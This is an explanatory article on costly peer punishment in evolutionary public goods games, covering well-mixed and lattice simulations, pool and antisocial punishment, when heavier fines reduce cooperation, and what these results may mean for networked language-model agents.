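# Costly peer punishment among networked AI agents: whether it sustains cooperation, and when heavier fines reduce it

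## The public goods game and the problem of paying to punish

The public goods game models a shared project that benefits a whole group, though no single member gains by paying for it. Each member decides whether to put a fixed sum into a common pool. The pool grows by some factor, and all members split it equally, including those who paid nothing. Economists run the game with volunteers in laboratories, and biologists and physicists simulate it on computers, often to study problems like overfishing or carbon emissions. Researchers now also run it with AI agents, since agents that work for different owners can draw on a shared resource too.

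Costly peer punishment is one remedy for the missing contributions. Players may fine those who did not contribute, but each fine also costs the player who imposes it. People do punish this way in laboratory experiments, and contributions usually rise when punishment is allowed. Theorists have had trouble explaining why punishment would last, because a player who leaves the fining to others saves money.

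### One group of five

In a group of five, for example, each player can contribute 1 unit to a pool, which is then multiplied by a synergy factor, r, of 3.8 and split equally. Players who contribute are cooperators, and those who do not are defectors. If all five contribute, the pool of 5 becomes 19 and each player receives 3.8, a net gain of 2.8. If nobody contributes, everybody gets 0.

A contribution of 1 turns into 3.8, which is split equally among the five players, so the giver gets back 0.76 and loses 0.24. This loss is the same whatever the other four do. If they all contribute, the fifth player earns 2.8 by contributing and 3.04 by holding back. If none of them does, the fifth player earns −0.24 by contributing and 0 by holding back. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) gives the general loss as the contribution times (1 − r/n), where r is the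 multiplier and n is the group size. Contributing leaves the individual worse off whenever r is smaller than n and benefits the group whenever r is larger than 1, so the dilemma exists when r is between 1 and n.

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues used the figure of 3.8 in *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), which simulates players on a grid who can fine each other. Their rules for fines are simple enough to work through by hand.

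### Adding fines

After the contributions, some players punish defectors. In the version that Helbing and colleagues use, a defector loses the fine, f, times the share of punishers among the other four members of the group. A punisher loses the punishment cost, c, times the share of defectors among the other four. The most a defector can be fined in one group is therefore f, which happens only if all four other members punish.

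When f is 0.3, four punishers take 0.30 from a defector, more than the 0.24 it saved by not contributing. Three punishers take only 0.225, which leaves the defector 0.015 ahead, so a single member who declines to punish is enough to remove the deterrent. A heavier fine requires fewer punishers. Three are enough when f is above 0.32, two when it is above 0.48, and above 0.96 one player can deter the other four alone.

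(Many other papers set the fine per punisher instead of per share, and their numbers look smaller than they are. A fine of 1 from each punisher in a group of five corresponds to f = 4 here.)

Contributing and punishing are separate choices, so there are four possible strategies. A plain cooperator contributes and does not punish. A punishing cooperator (PC) does both. A plain defector does neither. A punishing defector (PD) contributes nothing but pays to fine other defectors, and is fined by other punishers. Nobody in this model fines a player who contributed. Such antisocial punishment does occur in experiments with people, so leaving it out may make punishment look more effective than it is in real groups.

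Pool punishment is an institutional alternative to peer punishment in which players pay into a common fund for sanctions before they know whether anyone will defect. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, liken peer punishment to personally reprimanding a wrongdoer and pool punishment to paying taxes for a police force. A peer punisher pays per defector and pays nothing when there are none, while a contributor to the fund pays the same amount either way. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc point out in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) that peer punishers therefore earn exactly as much as plain cooperators once the defectors have gone, whereas pool punishers always earn less because they still pay into the fund.

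### How strategies spread

Players in these models do not reason about the game. They copy. Every so often a player compares its payoff with that of another player and may take over the other's strategy, and the better the other is doing, the likelier the switch. Helbing and colleagues use a common formula for this. If the other player is ahead by an amount d, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/K)),

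where K, which they set at 0.5, measures how error-prone the comparison is. With no difference in payoff the probability is one half. A lead of 0.24 raises it to about 62 per cent and a lead of 1 to about 88 per cent. Players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse, but over many comparisons the better-paid strategies gain ground.

In a well-mixed population, groups form at random. If such a population is very large and there is no punishment, cooperators do better than defectors under this rule only if the synergy factor r exceeds the group size. In a small population, the threshold is slightly higher. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, give a formula for the threshold when payoffs influence copying only weakly. For 100 players in groups of five, this formula gives a threshold of about 5.2, well above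 a synergy factor of 3.8.

### Why punishers disappear when anyone can meet anyone

Suppose the well-mixed population contains plain cooperators, defectors and punishing cooperators. Write y for the fraction of defectors and z for the fraction of punishing cooperators. Let B be what a player receives, on average, from the contributions of the other four members of its group. Since groups form at random, B is the same for everybody, and the average payoffs are:

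- plain cooperator: B − 0.24
- punishing cooperator: B − 0.24 − cy
- defector: B − fz

Within any one group, a defector earns 1 more than a plain cooperator, because both take the same share of the pool but only the cooperator put 1 into it. Averaged over many random groups, the gap shrinks to 0.24, because a contributor always gets back 0.76 from its own contribution.

In the first two lines, a plain cooperator earns cy more than a punishing cooperator, a difference that stays above zero as long as a single defector remains. The plain cooperator is a second-order free-rider because it contributes to the public good and benefits from the protection of the fines, but leaves the cost of imposing them to others. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, describe the sanctioning system as a second public good, open to the same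 exploitation as the first.

The first and third lines show that defectors do worse than plain cooperators only while fz is above 0.24. If f is 0.3, punishers must make up more than 80 per cent of the population for this to hold.

Suppose a population starts with 95 per cent punishing cooperators and 5 per cent plain cooperators, and a few defectors appear through error or experiment. Fines cost each defector about 0.285, so defectors earn less than everyone else and soon vanish. Meanwhile, punishers pay to impose the fines and plain cooperators do not, so a few players switch from punishing to plain cooperation. The effect is small. With c at 0.1 and 5 per cent defectors, plain cooperators earn 0.005 more than punishers, which raises the copying probability from 50 per cent to 50.25. But the advantage always favours plain cooperators. Once the defectors have gone, both kinds of cooperator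 earn the same, so nothing restores the old proportions and chance can shift them further. The next defectors to appear reduce the share of punishers a little more. When that share falls below 80 per cent, defectors start to spread, punishers' costs grow with every new defector, and the decline speeds up. Without punishers to protect them, plain cooperators again earn 0.24 less than defectors, and the population ends in universal defection.

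Sasaki and Uchida reach the same result using equations for a very large population. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) simulated 100 players in groups of five. Defectors took over in the long run even when every player began as a punisher. The fine was substantial, with each punisher taking 1 from each defector at a cost of 0.3 to itself, and r was 3.

A heavier fine delays this outcome but does not prevent it. It lowers the share of punishers needed to keep defectors out, from 80 per cent at f = 0.3 to 8 per cent at f = 3. But the plain cooperator's advantage over the punisher is cy, which does not depend on f. A heavy fine also cannot get punishment started among defectors, because a lone punisher pays nearly the full c in every group while the average defector loses very little. If only punishing cooperators and defectors are present, the punishers gain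 ground only once their share exceeds (0.24 + c)/(f + c). With c at 0.1, that threshold is 85 per cent for a fine of 0.3 and still 11 per cent for a fine of 3. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) confirms that in a well-mixed population a heavier fine shrinks the set of starting mixtures that lead to universal defection, but no fine eliminates that set.

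Hauert and colleagues found that also fining players who contribute but don't punish made little difference in their model. Sigmund and colleagues describe a practical difficulty with such fines. When everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so players who would punish look the same as those who would not, and second-order free-riders can spread unnoticed. In Hauert and colleagues' model, letting players sit out the game for a small safe income did help. With that option, and with random changes of strategy very rare, the population spent 72 per cent of its time in a state where everyone punished. Punishers also survived in the compulsory game if players switched strategy at random very often, but when they switched only occasionally, the result was defection. The option to sit out could matter for AI agents that are free to leave a shared project.

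### Neighbours, networks and AI agents

That calculation assumes that players meet at random, but people mostly deal with the same few others, and software agents might too. The simplest way to model this is a square lattice, a grid on which each player is linked only to its four nearest neighbours. The grid's opposite edges join, so players at the edges also have four neighbours. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and its payoff is the sum of what it earns in all five. The groups centred on its neighbours include players two steps away, so it plays with twelve others in all, but it copies only from its four nearest neighbours. A network is the more general case, in which players may be linked in any pattern.

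On the lattice the outcome can reverse, because punishing cooperators end up next to each other and largely escape competition from plain cooperators. Helbing and colleagues consider the limited number of neighbours the only crucial feature, and report that the exact group size and layout matter much less. However, in a companion paper, *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) expect universal defection to return when groups grow so large that everybody interacts with everybody. An online platform on which any agent can contact any other looks much like that case.

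The agents of most interest here are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses the actions. The model receives a description of the situation and returns a decision, such as how much to contribute or whom to fine, and the surrounding program carries it out. Experimenters have already let such agents punish each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), a study of how groups of AI agents arrive at rules, an agent can spend 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a public goods game with a punishment stage of the kind economists use with people.

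The lattice results do not carry over directly to such agents, because a language-model agent has no built-in rule that makes it copy a neighbour with a higher payoff. Instead, the agent may adjust after seeing how others fared, its owner may borrow instructions from a more successful agent, or a developer may retrain it. Those who affect an agent's payoff (its interaction network) may also be quite different from those it takes its behaviour from (its copying network). On the lattice, the same grid determines both networks. A player copies from its four nearest neighbours, and its payoff depends on those four and on the eight players just beyond them.

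The open questions are whether clustering can keep punishment from dying out in the networks AI agents actually form, and how a heavier fine affects cooperation once punishment persists.

The effect of a heavier fine depends on who punishes. When the punishers are cooperators, Helbing and colleagues found that cooperation on the lattice rises with the fine until no defectors remain. When the punishers are defectors, cooperation rises at first, then falls, and at very high fines returns to its level without punishment. Both results assume that the punisher's cost stays fixed as the fine rises, and that assumption matters. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, made punishers cover the fines in full, so heavier fines cost them more, and beyond a certain point cooperation fell even though cooperators did all the punishing. The agents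 that pay 1 token for every 3 they remove must also pay more to impose a heavier fine, though they pay less per token removed.

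## Lattice simulations: how punishing cooperators survive by clustering

In a well-mixed population, punishing cooperators lose out to plain cooperators, who meet the same defectors but do not pay to fine them. On a lattice, the two strategies can end up in different places, where they no longer meet the same defectors. Helbing and colleagues simulated this with only three strategies at a time: plain cooperators, defectors and one kind of punisher. In the simulations described first, the punishers also cooperate.

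### The simulation, step by step

1. The program puts one player on every site of the lattice and assigns strategies at random, so that about a third of the players are plain cooperators, a third defectors and a third punishing cooperators.
2. It picks a player x at random, and then one of x's four nearest neighbours, y.
3. It works out the payoffs of both under the rules given earlier, adding up what each player earns in its five groups after fines and punishment costs. The totals are Px and Py.
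4. Player y takes over x's strategy with the probability that the copying formula gives for a lead of Px − Py.
5. The program goes back to step 2. One iteration consists of as many repetitions as there are players, so each player gets one chance, on average, to pass on its strategy.

Helbing and colleagues used large lattices, with 400 to 3000 sites per side (160,000 to 9 million players), because a strategy can die out by chance on a small one. Runs lasted up to a million iterations, until the shares of the strategies settled, and the results were averaged over 5 to 30 runs.

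Because payoffs add up over five groups, the differences between neighbours' payoffs are often large compared with K. If x's payoff is 3 higher than y's, y copies x with 99.8 per cent probability.

### What happens as the fine rises

Even without punishment, cooperators on the lattice coexist with defectors once the synergy factor r exceeds 3.74, and they replace them entirely above 5.49. Helbing and colleagues took these thresholds from *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009), in which Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó ran the same game without punishers.

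At r = 3.8, the value used in the main simulations, cooperators barely survive when nobody punishes. Szolnoki and colleagues report about two defectors for every cooperator.

Helbing and colleagues then added punishing cooperators and raised the fine, keeping the cost c at 0.1. Very small fines changed nothing, because the punishers died out. At a certain fine, punishing cooperators abruptly replaced the plain cooperators and coexisted with the defectors. As the fine rose further, the share of defectors fell steadily, reaching zero at a fine of about 0.326. Heavier fines had no further effect because no defectors were left to punish, and no increase in the fine ever reduced cooperation.

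Near the threshold fine of 0.326, the share of defectors shrinks roughly in proportion to (0.326 − f)^0.584, where f is the fine. The same law describes how an infection dies out in simple grid models. Halving the distance to the threshold removes only about a third of the remaining defectors, so the last of them disappear within a very narrow range of fines.

At every punishment cost c that Helbing and colleagues examined, a large enough fine left only punishing cooperators on the lattice. As the fine rises, the lattice passes through a stage where defectors and punishing cooperators coexist, provided c is below about 0.65. Above that cost, it changes directly from the unpunished mixture of cooperators and defectors to punishing cooperators alone.

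### From a random mixture to separate islands

Before that result emerges, defectors spread almost everywhere within a few iterations. Helbing and colleagues followed one case in detail, with a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2. Two neighbours share two of their five groups, and in each shared group a defector earns exactly 1 more than a plain cooperator. In the random starting mixture, it also earns an average of 0.24 more in each of the other three groups, for a total lead of 2.72. Only a third of the players punish at this stage, so fines reduce that lead by only about 0.45.

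Cooperation survives only in scattered islands where contributors happened to sit close together. At first these islands contain both plain and punishing cooperators. Away from the edges there are no defectors, so punishers have no one to punish and both kinds earn the same. A player of either kind then copies a neighbour of the other kind with probability one half. In a large area, this random drift takes a very long time to let one strategy take over, but the islands are small, and in most of them it happens soon.

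After that, islands of plain cooperators and islands of punishing cooperators each face the surrounding defectors alone. Plain cooperators lose ground to defectors, who then lose it to punishing cooperators, so punishing cooperators replace plain ones even though the two hardly ever compete directly. The separation into islands was well under way after 40 iterations. By 150, punishing cooperators had replaced most of the plain ones, and by 1,000 only defectors and punishing cooperators were left.

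Clustering lets punishing cooperators on the lattice avoid the second-order free-rider problem. A plain cooperator still earns more than a punishing cooperator with the same neighbours, but once the two types form separate clusters, they seldom have the same neighbours.

### Payoffs at the border

An example shows why punishers do better against defectors. Suppose a straight border separates punishing cooperators from defectors, and r = 3.8, so each contribution is worth 0.76 to every member of the group.

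A punishing cooperator on the border belongs to five groups with 25 places in total, of which contributors fill 18 (counting the player itself five times) and defectors fill 7. It receives 18 × 0.76 = 13.68, pays 5 in contributions and spends 7c/4 on punishment, which leaves 8.68 − 1.75c. Punishing cooperators fill only 7 of the 25 places in the opposite defector's groups, so the defector receives 5.32 and loses 1.75f in fines.

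The contributor earns far more than the defector even if both f and c are zero, so a straight front of contributors advances into defector territory with or without punishment.

Fronts do not stay straight, however, because copying is partly random. Fines matter most when a defector occasionally ends up surrounded by contributors. A lone defector among punishing cooperators shares each of its five groups with four contributors, so it earns 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 and loses 5f in fines. Each adjacent cooperator shares two groups with the defector and earns 12.48 − 0.5c. Without punishment, the defector earns 2.72 more than these neighbours, and they are very likely to copy it.

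This one defector pays the fine in all five groups, while twelve players share the cost of punishing it. If f and c are equal, the defector loses ten times as much as any one of its neighbours pays to punish it.

Even so, a fine of 0.326 does not remove the lone defector's lead. That would take a fine of 0.544 + 0.1c, or about 0.55 when c is 0.1. Defectors still die out at 0.326, partly because a successful defector has fewer contributors to exploit once its neighbours have copied it. The table gives the payoffs for this and other arrangements at r = 3.8.

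| Arrangement | Punishing cooperator earns | Neighbouring defector earns | With f = 0.33 and c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 8.68 − 1.75c | 5.32 − 1.75f | 8.51 against 4.74 |
| One defector among punishers | 12.48 − 0.5c | 15.20 − 5f | 12.43 against 13.55 |
| Two-by-two block of defectors among punishers | 10.20 − 1.25c | 10.64 − 3.5f | 10.08 against 9.49 |
| Two-by-two block of punishers among defectors | 3.36 − 3.5c | 3.80 − 1.25f | 3.01 against 3.39 |
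| Corner of a three-by-three block of punishers among defectors | 4.88 − 3c | 3.80 − 1.25f | 4.58 against 3.39 |

Without fines, a block of four defectors still earns more than the contributors around it and goes on growing. With a fine of 0.33 it earns less and tends to shrink. So a fine of this size does not keep defectors from breaking in, but it stops them from getting far. (The exact threshold depends on all the irregular shapes that occur in between, and only the simulation can supply it.)

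The last two rows show that islands need a minimum size. Four punishers in a square earn less than the defectors next to them, while punishers in a block of nine earn more, even at the corners. Punishing also puts a small island at a disadvantage. In a block of four, each punisher loses 3.5c and each neighbouring defector loses only 1.25f, so unless the fine is nearly three times the cost, the punishers would do better against defectors if they did not punish. Punishers benefit from fining when they outnumber the defectors they face.

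The copying rule also requires a larger fine than would be needed to deter a player who calculates its own best move. The lone defector would earn 14 if it contributed instead, so any fine above 0.24 would leave it worse off for defecting. But under the copying rule it compares its payoff with that of a neighbour, who earns only 12.48 because of the defection. An AI agent that reasoned about its own payoff would therefore respond to a lighter fine than one that imitated its highest-earning neighbour.

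### Four strategies, and the time after the defectors have gone

In their companion paper, Helbing and colleagues started the lattice with equal shares of all four strategies. The punishing defectors usually died out early because they bore the cost of punishing and were also fined. They lasted only when punishment cost very little, and then they coexisted with punishing cooperators. Otherwise the results were almost the same as with three strategies.

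The early stages of a run can wrongly suggest that punishment fails. In one run with r at 4.4 and both f and c at 0.1, defectors dominated after 10 iterations and plain cooperators after 100. By iteration 500, plain and punishing cooperators had formed separate areas with defectors between them. By 2,000, the plain cooperators were gone, and punishing cooperators made up a large majority, with a few defectors remaining.

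When the fine is high, defectors can disappear before plain cooperators do. With nobody left to punish, punishing and plain cooperators earn the same, so their shares change only through slow random drift. Helbing and colleagues ran some simulations for 10 million iterations to see how this drift ended. Punishing cooperators won because they were already the majority when the last defectors vanished.

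Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003) simulated groups of three on a lattice in *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*. Hauert (2007) describes the results in *Reward & Punishment*, an online tutorial with running simulations. Punishment lowered the synergy factor that cooperation needs and ended the coexistence of cooperators and defectors. Depending on the starting mixture, the lattice ended up with either only defectors or a frozen pattern of plain and punishing cooperators. At higher synergy factors, this pattern contained fewer punishers because plain cooperators could more easily displace defectors without their help.

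Reputation favoured the punishers. In this version, players had a small chance, for example 10 per cent, of learning whether the others in their group punished. Players who normally contributed would withhold their contributions if they knew that nobody would fine them. This hurt plain cooperators but not punishers, who came to dominate at most synergy factors. Punishers thus benefited individually from being known as punishers, which they do not in the model of Helbing and colleagues.

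A few new defectors can have the same effect as reputation. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) let players occasionally switch to a random strategy. They started a lattice of 2.56 million players with 60 per cent punishing and 40 per cent plain cooperators. Without random switches, the proportions hardly changed over 10,000 iterations. With a switching probability of one in a million, or two or three switches per iteration across the whole lattice, punishing cooperators spread quickly. Defectors appeared, invaded the areas of plain cooperators and then lost those areas to punishers. But in a well-mixed population, new defectors gradually reduce punishment.

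On the lattice, frequent random switching between strategies removes the punishers' advantage because it scatters defectors through every cluster. In one example, with f and c both at 0.6, punishing cooperators stayed dominant up to a switching probability of about one in a thousand. At one in a hundred or more, defectors took over almost completely. Punishers can withstand more switching when the fine is heavier, but there is still a limit. This could matter for AI agents, whose behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to their neighbours, such as a new model version or a rewritten prompt.

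### When plain cooperators settle along the border

Separation can also fail at the border. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, studied harsher peer punishment, in which every punisher in a group imposes the full fine on each defector and pays the full cost each time. At a synergy factor of 2 and a cost of 0.8, punishing cooperators could invade defectors once the fine exceeded about 1.0 (equivalent to f = 4 in the main model). But when plain cooperators were also present, defectors generally won at fines of up to 1.48.

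Along the border, fines and costs reduce the incomes of both defectors and punishers so much that plain cooperators, who contribute but do not punish, earn more than either. Plain cooperators therefore form a layer one player deep between the two sides. Some of them drift into the punishers' territory, where they earn as much as the punishers do. Defectors break through wherever several plain cooperators gather at the border. All three strategies survived at fines between 1.48 and 2.10, and the punishing cooperators won outright above 2.10. Cooperation still rose with the fine, but the plain cooperators' second-order free-riding made the necessary fine about twice as large.

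Plain cooperators can help punishers survive. Flores, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Symbiotic behaviour in the Public Goods Game with altruistic punishment*, found that when the cost of punishing was low, clusters of punishers thrived on their own because they shared it. At higher costs, neither punishers nor plain cooperators could survive among defectors without the other, but together they could form an arrangement on the lattice that protected both. In both studies, the outcome depends on which strategies are neighbours, and together they show that punishers can survive either separated from plain cooperators or alongside them.

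### Pool punishment on the lattice

Pool punishers keep paying after the defectors are gone, which changes the result on the lattice. In the model of Szolnoki and colleagues, a pool punisher pays a cost c in each of its five groups, whether or not they contain defectors. Each defector in a group with at least one pool punisher pays a fine f, and more pool punishers do not increase it.

Plain cooperators, who avoid that payment, always invade pool punishers' territory. Pool punishers invade defectors if the fine is high enough, and defectors invade plain cooperators if the synergy factor is low enough. When both conditions hold, the three strategies form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and all three can survive by continually displacing one another on the lattice. Pool punishers can therefore last on the lattice without fining plain cooperators, which they must do to last in a well-mixed population.

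Under pool punishment, a heavier fine does not reliably increase cooperation. At r = 3.8 and a low cost, cooperation first rises with the fine, as it does under peer punishment, and only defectors and pool punishers remain on the lattice. At still higher fines, defectors become scarcer, and the plain cooperators they exploit return and displace pool punishers. With c at 0.1, a high enough fine eliminates pool punishers altogether, leaving the same mixture of cooperators and defectors as without punishment. Pool punishers also cooperate, so the heavier fine reduces cooperation here even though no defector punishes.

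Population size can also change the outcome of these simulations. At r = 2, with a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a lattice with 390 sites per side ended up with only pool punishers. That outcome was not stable, because when Szolnoki and colleagues placed it next to an area where all three strategies kept displacing one another, the three-strategy mixture took over. To get the correct result from a random start, they needed more than 1,500 sites per side, or over 2 million players. Groups of AI agents in experiments are far smaller, so which strategies survive in them will often depend on chance.

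Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó put peer punishers and pool punishers on the same lattice. Pool punishers always died out under the harsher form of peer punishment. In the main model, where each peer punisher imposed a quarter of the fine and paid a quarter of the cost, pool punishers could survive, but at r = 3.8 they did so only if c was below about 0.025. Peer punishers prevailed over most of the range.

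Having both peer and pool punishers could even be worse than having only one kind. At r = 2, with a cost of 0.1 and a fine slightly below 0.98, pool punishers could invade defectors if they formed a large enough area. But if that area contained even one plain cooperator or peer punisher, that agent's strategy displaced the pool punishers and was then too weak to hold off the defectors, who took over the whole lattice. Adding a central sanctioning fund therefore does not necessarily improve a system in which agents already fine each other.

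### Punishers who do not always punish

In all these models, a punisher fines every defector it meets. Real punishers are less consistent, and agents with different owners would presumably differ in how readily they punish. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, set defectors against six classes of contributor, who punished 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. Those who punished in a given round shared the cost, which equalled the total amount the defectors lost.

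At r = 3.5, where plain cooperators cannot survive alone, contributors took over the lattice once the fine reached 0.42. Chen and colleagues then tested each class of punisher alone against defectors at that fine. Players who punished 80 or 100 per cent of the time beat the defectors, but those who punished 60 per cent of the time did not. When the 60-per-cent class and the constant punishers started together, both survived, and the 60-per-cent class ended up with almost half the lattice. Players who punished only 40 per cent of the time died out even when they started with constant punishers.

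Each class's survival depended on how fast it lost ground to the defectors. The 60-per-cent punishers retreated slowly enough for the constant punishers to eliminate the defectors first. All contributors then earned the same, so the 60-per-cent punishers were no longer at a disadvantage. The 40-per-cent punishers died out before the defectors were eliminated.

Cooperators who punish only some of the time can also displace those who always punish. At r = 4.0, where some cooperators survive without any punishment, a fine of about 0.2 was too small to eliminate the defectors. The only other class to survive was the one that punished 60 per cent of the time. Because defectors remained, the classes continued to earn different payoffs, and the class with the highest payoff displaced the others. A heavier fine eliminated the defectors before this could happen, so several classes survived.

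Variety among the punishers also changed the effect of very heavy fines. Heavier fines cost the punishers more in this model, so if they all punish equally often, cooperation can fall again when the fine gets too high. With the six classes present at r = 3.5, total cooperation kept rising with the fine until every player cooperated. At high fines, cooperators who never punished made up a considerable share of the population, although they would have died out at once without the punishers.

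In the more recent *Context-sensitive norm enforcement*, some punishers fine at a constant rate, while others adjust their fines to how many group members contribute.

The full study, *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025), compares two versions of this rule. The adjustable punishers fine more heavily when at least half of the group contributes in one version, and when fewer than half contribute in the other. Adjusting fines this way can reduce what punishers spend.

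## Lattice simulations: when a heavier fine lowers cooperation

When punishing cooperators pay a fixed cost to fine defectors, a heavier fine either raises cooperation on the lattice or has no effect on it. Helbing and colleagues also replaced the punishing cooperators with punishing defectors in the same simulation, and found that a heavier fine can then lower cooperation.

### The rise and fall of cooperation

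Defectors who punish survive only if the punishment cost c is very low. At r = 3.8, they die out at any fine once c exceeds 0.095, and the lattice keeps the same mixture of cooperators and non-punishing defectors that it has without punishment.

Below that cost, very small fines still change nothing. At a certain fine, punishing defectors suddenly replace the plain ones but reach only about half their former share, so cooperators rise from about a third of the lattice to about two-thirds. As the fine rises further, punishing defectors become scarcer and cooperators gain a little more. Once the fine is high enough for plain defectors to return, cooperation falls and punishing defectors decline until they vanish, leaving the same mixture of cooperators and plain defectors as with no fine. Physicists call this return to an earlier state a reentrant transition.

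At a cost of 0.01, cooperation peaks at a fine of about 2.17, where plain defectors return. Punishing defectors disappear at a fine of about 3.88. Both changes are gradual, and near its threshold each strategy's share shrinks by almost the same law as the share of the last defectors in the model with punishing cooperators.

### Why the two strategies need each other

A punishing defector can earn more than a plain defector beside it, because the plain defector has a punisher as a neighbour and the punisher does not fine itself. If both had identical neighbours, the punisher would always earn less, since both would lose the same amount in fines and only the punisher would bear the cost of punishing. When the two stand together among cooperators, the plain defector loses f/2 in fines and the punisher loses only c/2. With a fine of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05, the punisher earns 0.275 more, so the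 plain defector copies it with a probability of about 63 per cent.

Among defectors the advantage is harder to get. A lone punisher surrounded only by plain defectors bears the full cost in all five of its groups, 5c in total, while each of its nearest neighbours loses only f/2. It does better than them only if the fine is more than ten times the cost, which helps explain why the cost of punishing has to be so low in this model.

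Punishing defectors also need cooperators to exploit, and cooperators, who do not punish, need others to keep plain defectors scarce. Helbing and colleagues describe this as an alliance that works only in the right mixture. Cooperators who moved alone into territory taken from plain defectors would have too few punishers nearby and would soon lose it again, while punishing defectors who moved in alone would have too few contributors to exploit. The two strategies therefore advance together in an almost constant ratio.

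The mixture takes time to form. In a run with a fine of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05, both kinds of defectors first exploited the randomly placed cooperators. The plain defectors gained more from this and nearly crowded out the punishers. By iteration 200 the right mixture had formed in some areas, and it then spread and pushed the plain defectors back.

### Why a heavy fine thins out the punishers

Punishing defectors fine both plain defectors and each other, so the fine limits how densely they can occupy the lattice. The table gives payoffs for a few punishing defectors among plain cooperators at r = 3.8. Where neighbouring cooperators earn different amounts, it lists the highest.

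| Punishing defectors among cooperators | Each one earns | Neighbouring cooperator earns | Fine that removes the lead (c = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 15.20 | 12.48 | none |
| Two side by side | 13.68 − 0.5(f + c) | 11.72 | 3.91 |
| Two-by-two block | 10.64 − 1.5(f + c) | 10.20 | 0.28 |

A block of four plain defectors would earn 0.44 more than the cooperators around it and would tend to grow. A block of four punishing defectors earns less than those cooperators once the fine exceeds 0.28, so it tends to break up. Pairs withstand much heavier fines, and a single punisher with no other defector in its groups pays nothing at all. (That the figure for pairs is so close to the simulated 3.88 is probably a coincidence, since the real patterns are much less regular.)

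A moderate fine therefore helps cooperators both by holding back plain defectors and by keeping the punishers from crowding together. A very heavy fine leaves the punishers too far apart. Each can fine only the twelve other players in its groups, so plain defectors spread wherever no punisher is within reach.

The synergy factor r matters for a similar reason. As r rises, the highest cost at which punishing defectors can survive falls, reaching zero at about r = 4.7. Cooperators then do so well that they leave too few sites for defectors of any kind, and the alliance never gets enough punishers.

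### Whose fines do harm

The title *Punish, but not too hard* fits only the simulations in which defectors punish. When the punishers cooperate, raising fines beyond the level that eliminates defectors has no further effect.

Cooperation also declines only under narrow conditions. In the companion simulations with all four strategies, defectors who punish usually died out early, and without them a heavy fine has no alliance to break. The cost of punishing also has to stay fixed while the fine rises. At a cost of 0.01, cooperation starts to fall only when the fine is more than 200 times that cost. The language-model agents in *Internal vs. External* take away only 3 tokens for each one they spend.

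Cooperators' fines can still backfire under other rules, as they did for pool punishers and for peer punishers who had to cover the whole fine themselves. It can also matter whom the punishers fine. In *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, Wen, He and colleagues (2025) used a lattice on which each player has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and plays a separate two-person game with each. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.2 and the cooperator loses 0.2. Direct punishers fined defectors among their eight neighbours, while indirect punishers fined defectors among the sixteen players in the next ring out.

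With direct punishment at a cost of 0.03 per fine, punishing cooperators began to spread at a fine of about 0.12, and defection disappeared at 0.26. With indirect punishment, cooperation appeared at a lower fine, 0.1. But as the fine rose, plain cooperators gradually replaced the punishers, and cooperation disappeared. It returned only above 0.58, and defection did not disappear until the fine reached 0.66.

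On this lattice, a heavier fine reduced cooperation over a certain range, even though cooperators could punish and the cost of each fine stayed the same. A likely reason is that punishers fine players two steps away. This weakens the defectors who threaten the punisher's neighbours, and those neighbours may be plain cooperators, who benefit without punishing anyone. Direct punishment, by contrast, weakens the defectors that compete with the punisher for territory. Wen and colleagues used lattices of 10,000 to 160,000 players, which is small for this literature, so strategies dying out by chance may have affected the exact range.

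### Defectors who fine contributors

In all of these models, only defectors are fined. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) adds defectors who fine cooperators. These antisocial punishers fine plain and punishing cooperators alike, whether or not a cooperator has fined them first, so they are not retaliating. They compete with plain cooperators, plain defectors and punishing cooperators. Both kinds of punisher impose the same fine and bear the same cost.

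At r = 3.8, where some cooperators survive without any punishment, antisocial punishment did almost no harm to cooperation. At a punishment cost of 0.4, punishing cooperators replaced plain cooperators at a fine of 0.229 and eliminated all defectors at 0.361, and antisocial punishers never became established. At a cost of only 0.02, antisocial punishers displaced plain defectors once the fine reached 0.284, and the share of punishing cooperators dipped slightly. That share recovered as the fine rose a little further, and soon only punishing cooperators were left.

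At r = 3.0, cooperators cannot survive without punishment, and antisocial punishment becomes a threat. When Szolnoki and Perc put only punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers on the lattice, cooperation died out at every fine and cost. But when all four strategies were present, punishing cooperators could take over the whole lattice.

Free-riding among the defectors saved the punishing cooperators. An antisocial punisher near contributors pays to fine them, while a plain defector beside it does not. The plain defector therefore earns more and spreads into the antisocial punishers' territory. Meanwhile, punishing cooperators fine the plain defectors next to them and take over their sites. As a result, a thin layer of plain defectors forms around each cluster of punishing cooperators and moves outward as the cluster grows, keeping the antisocial punishers at a distance. Once the antisocial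 punishers are gone, the punishing cooperators take over the layer too.

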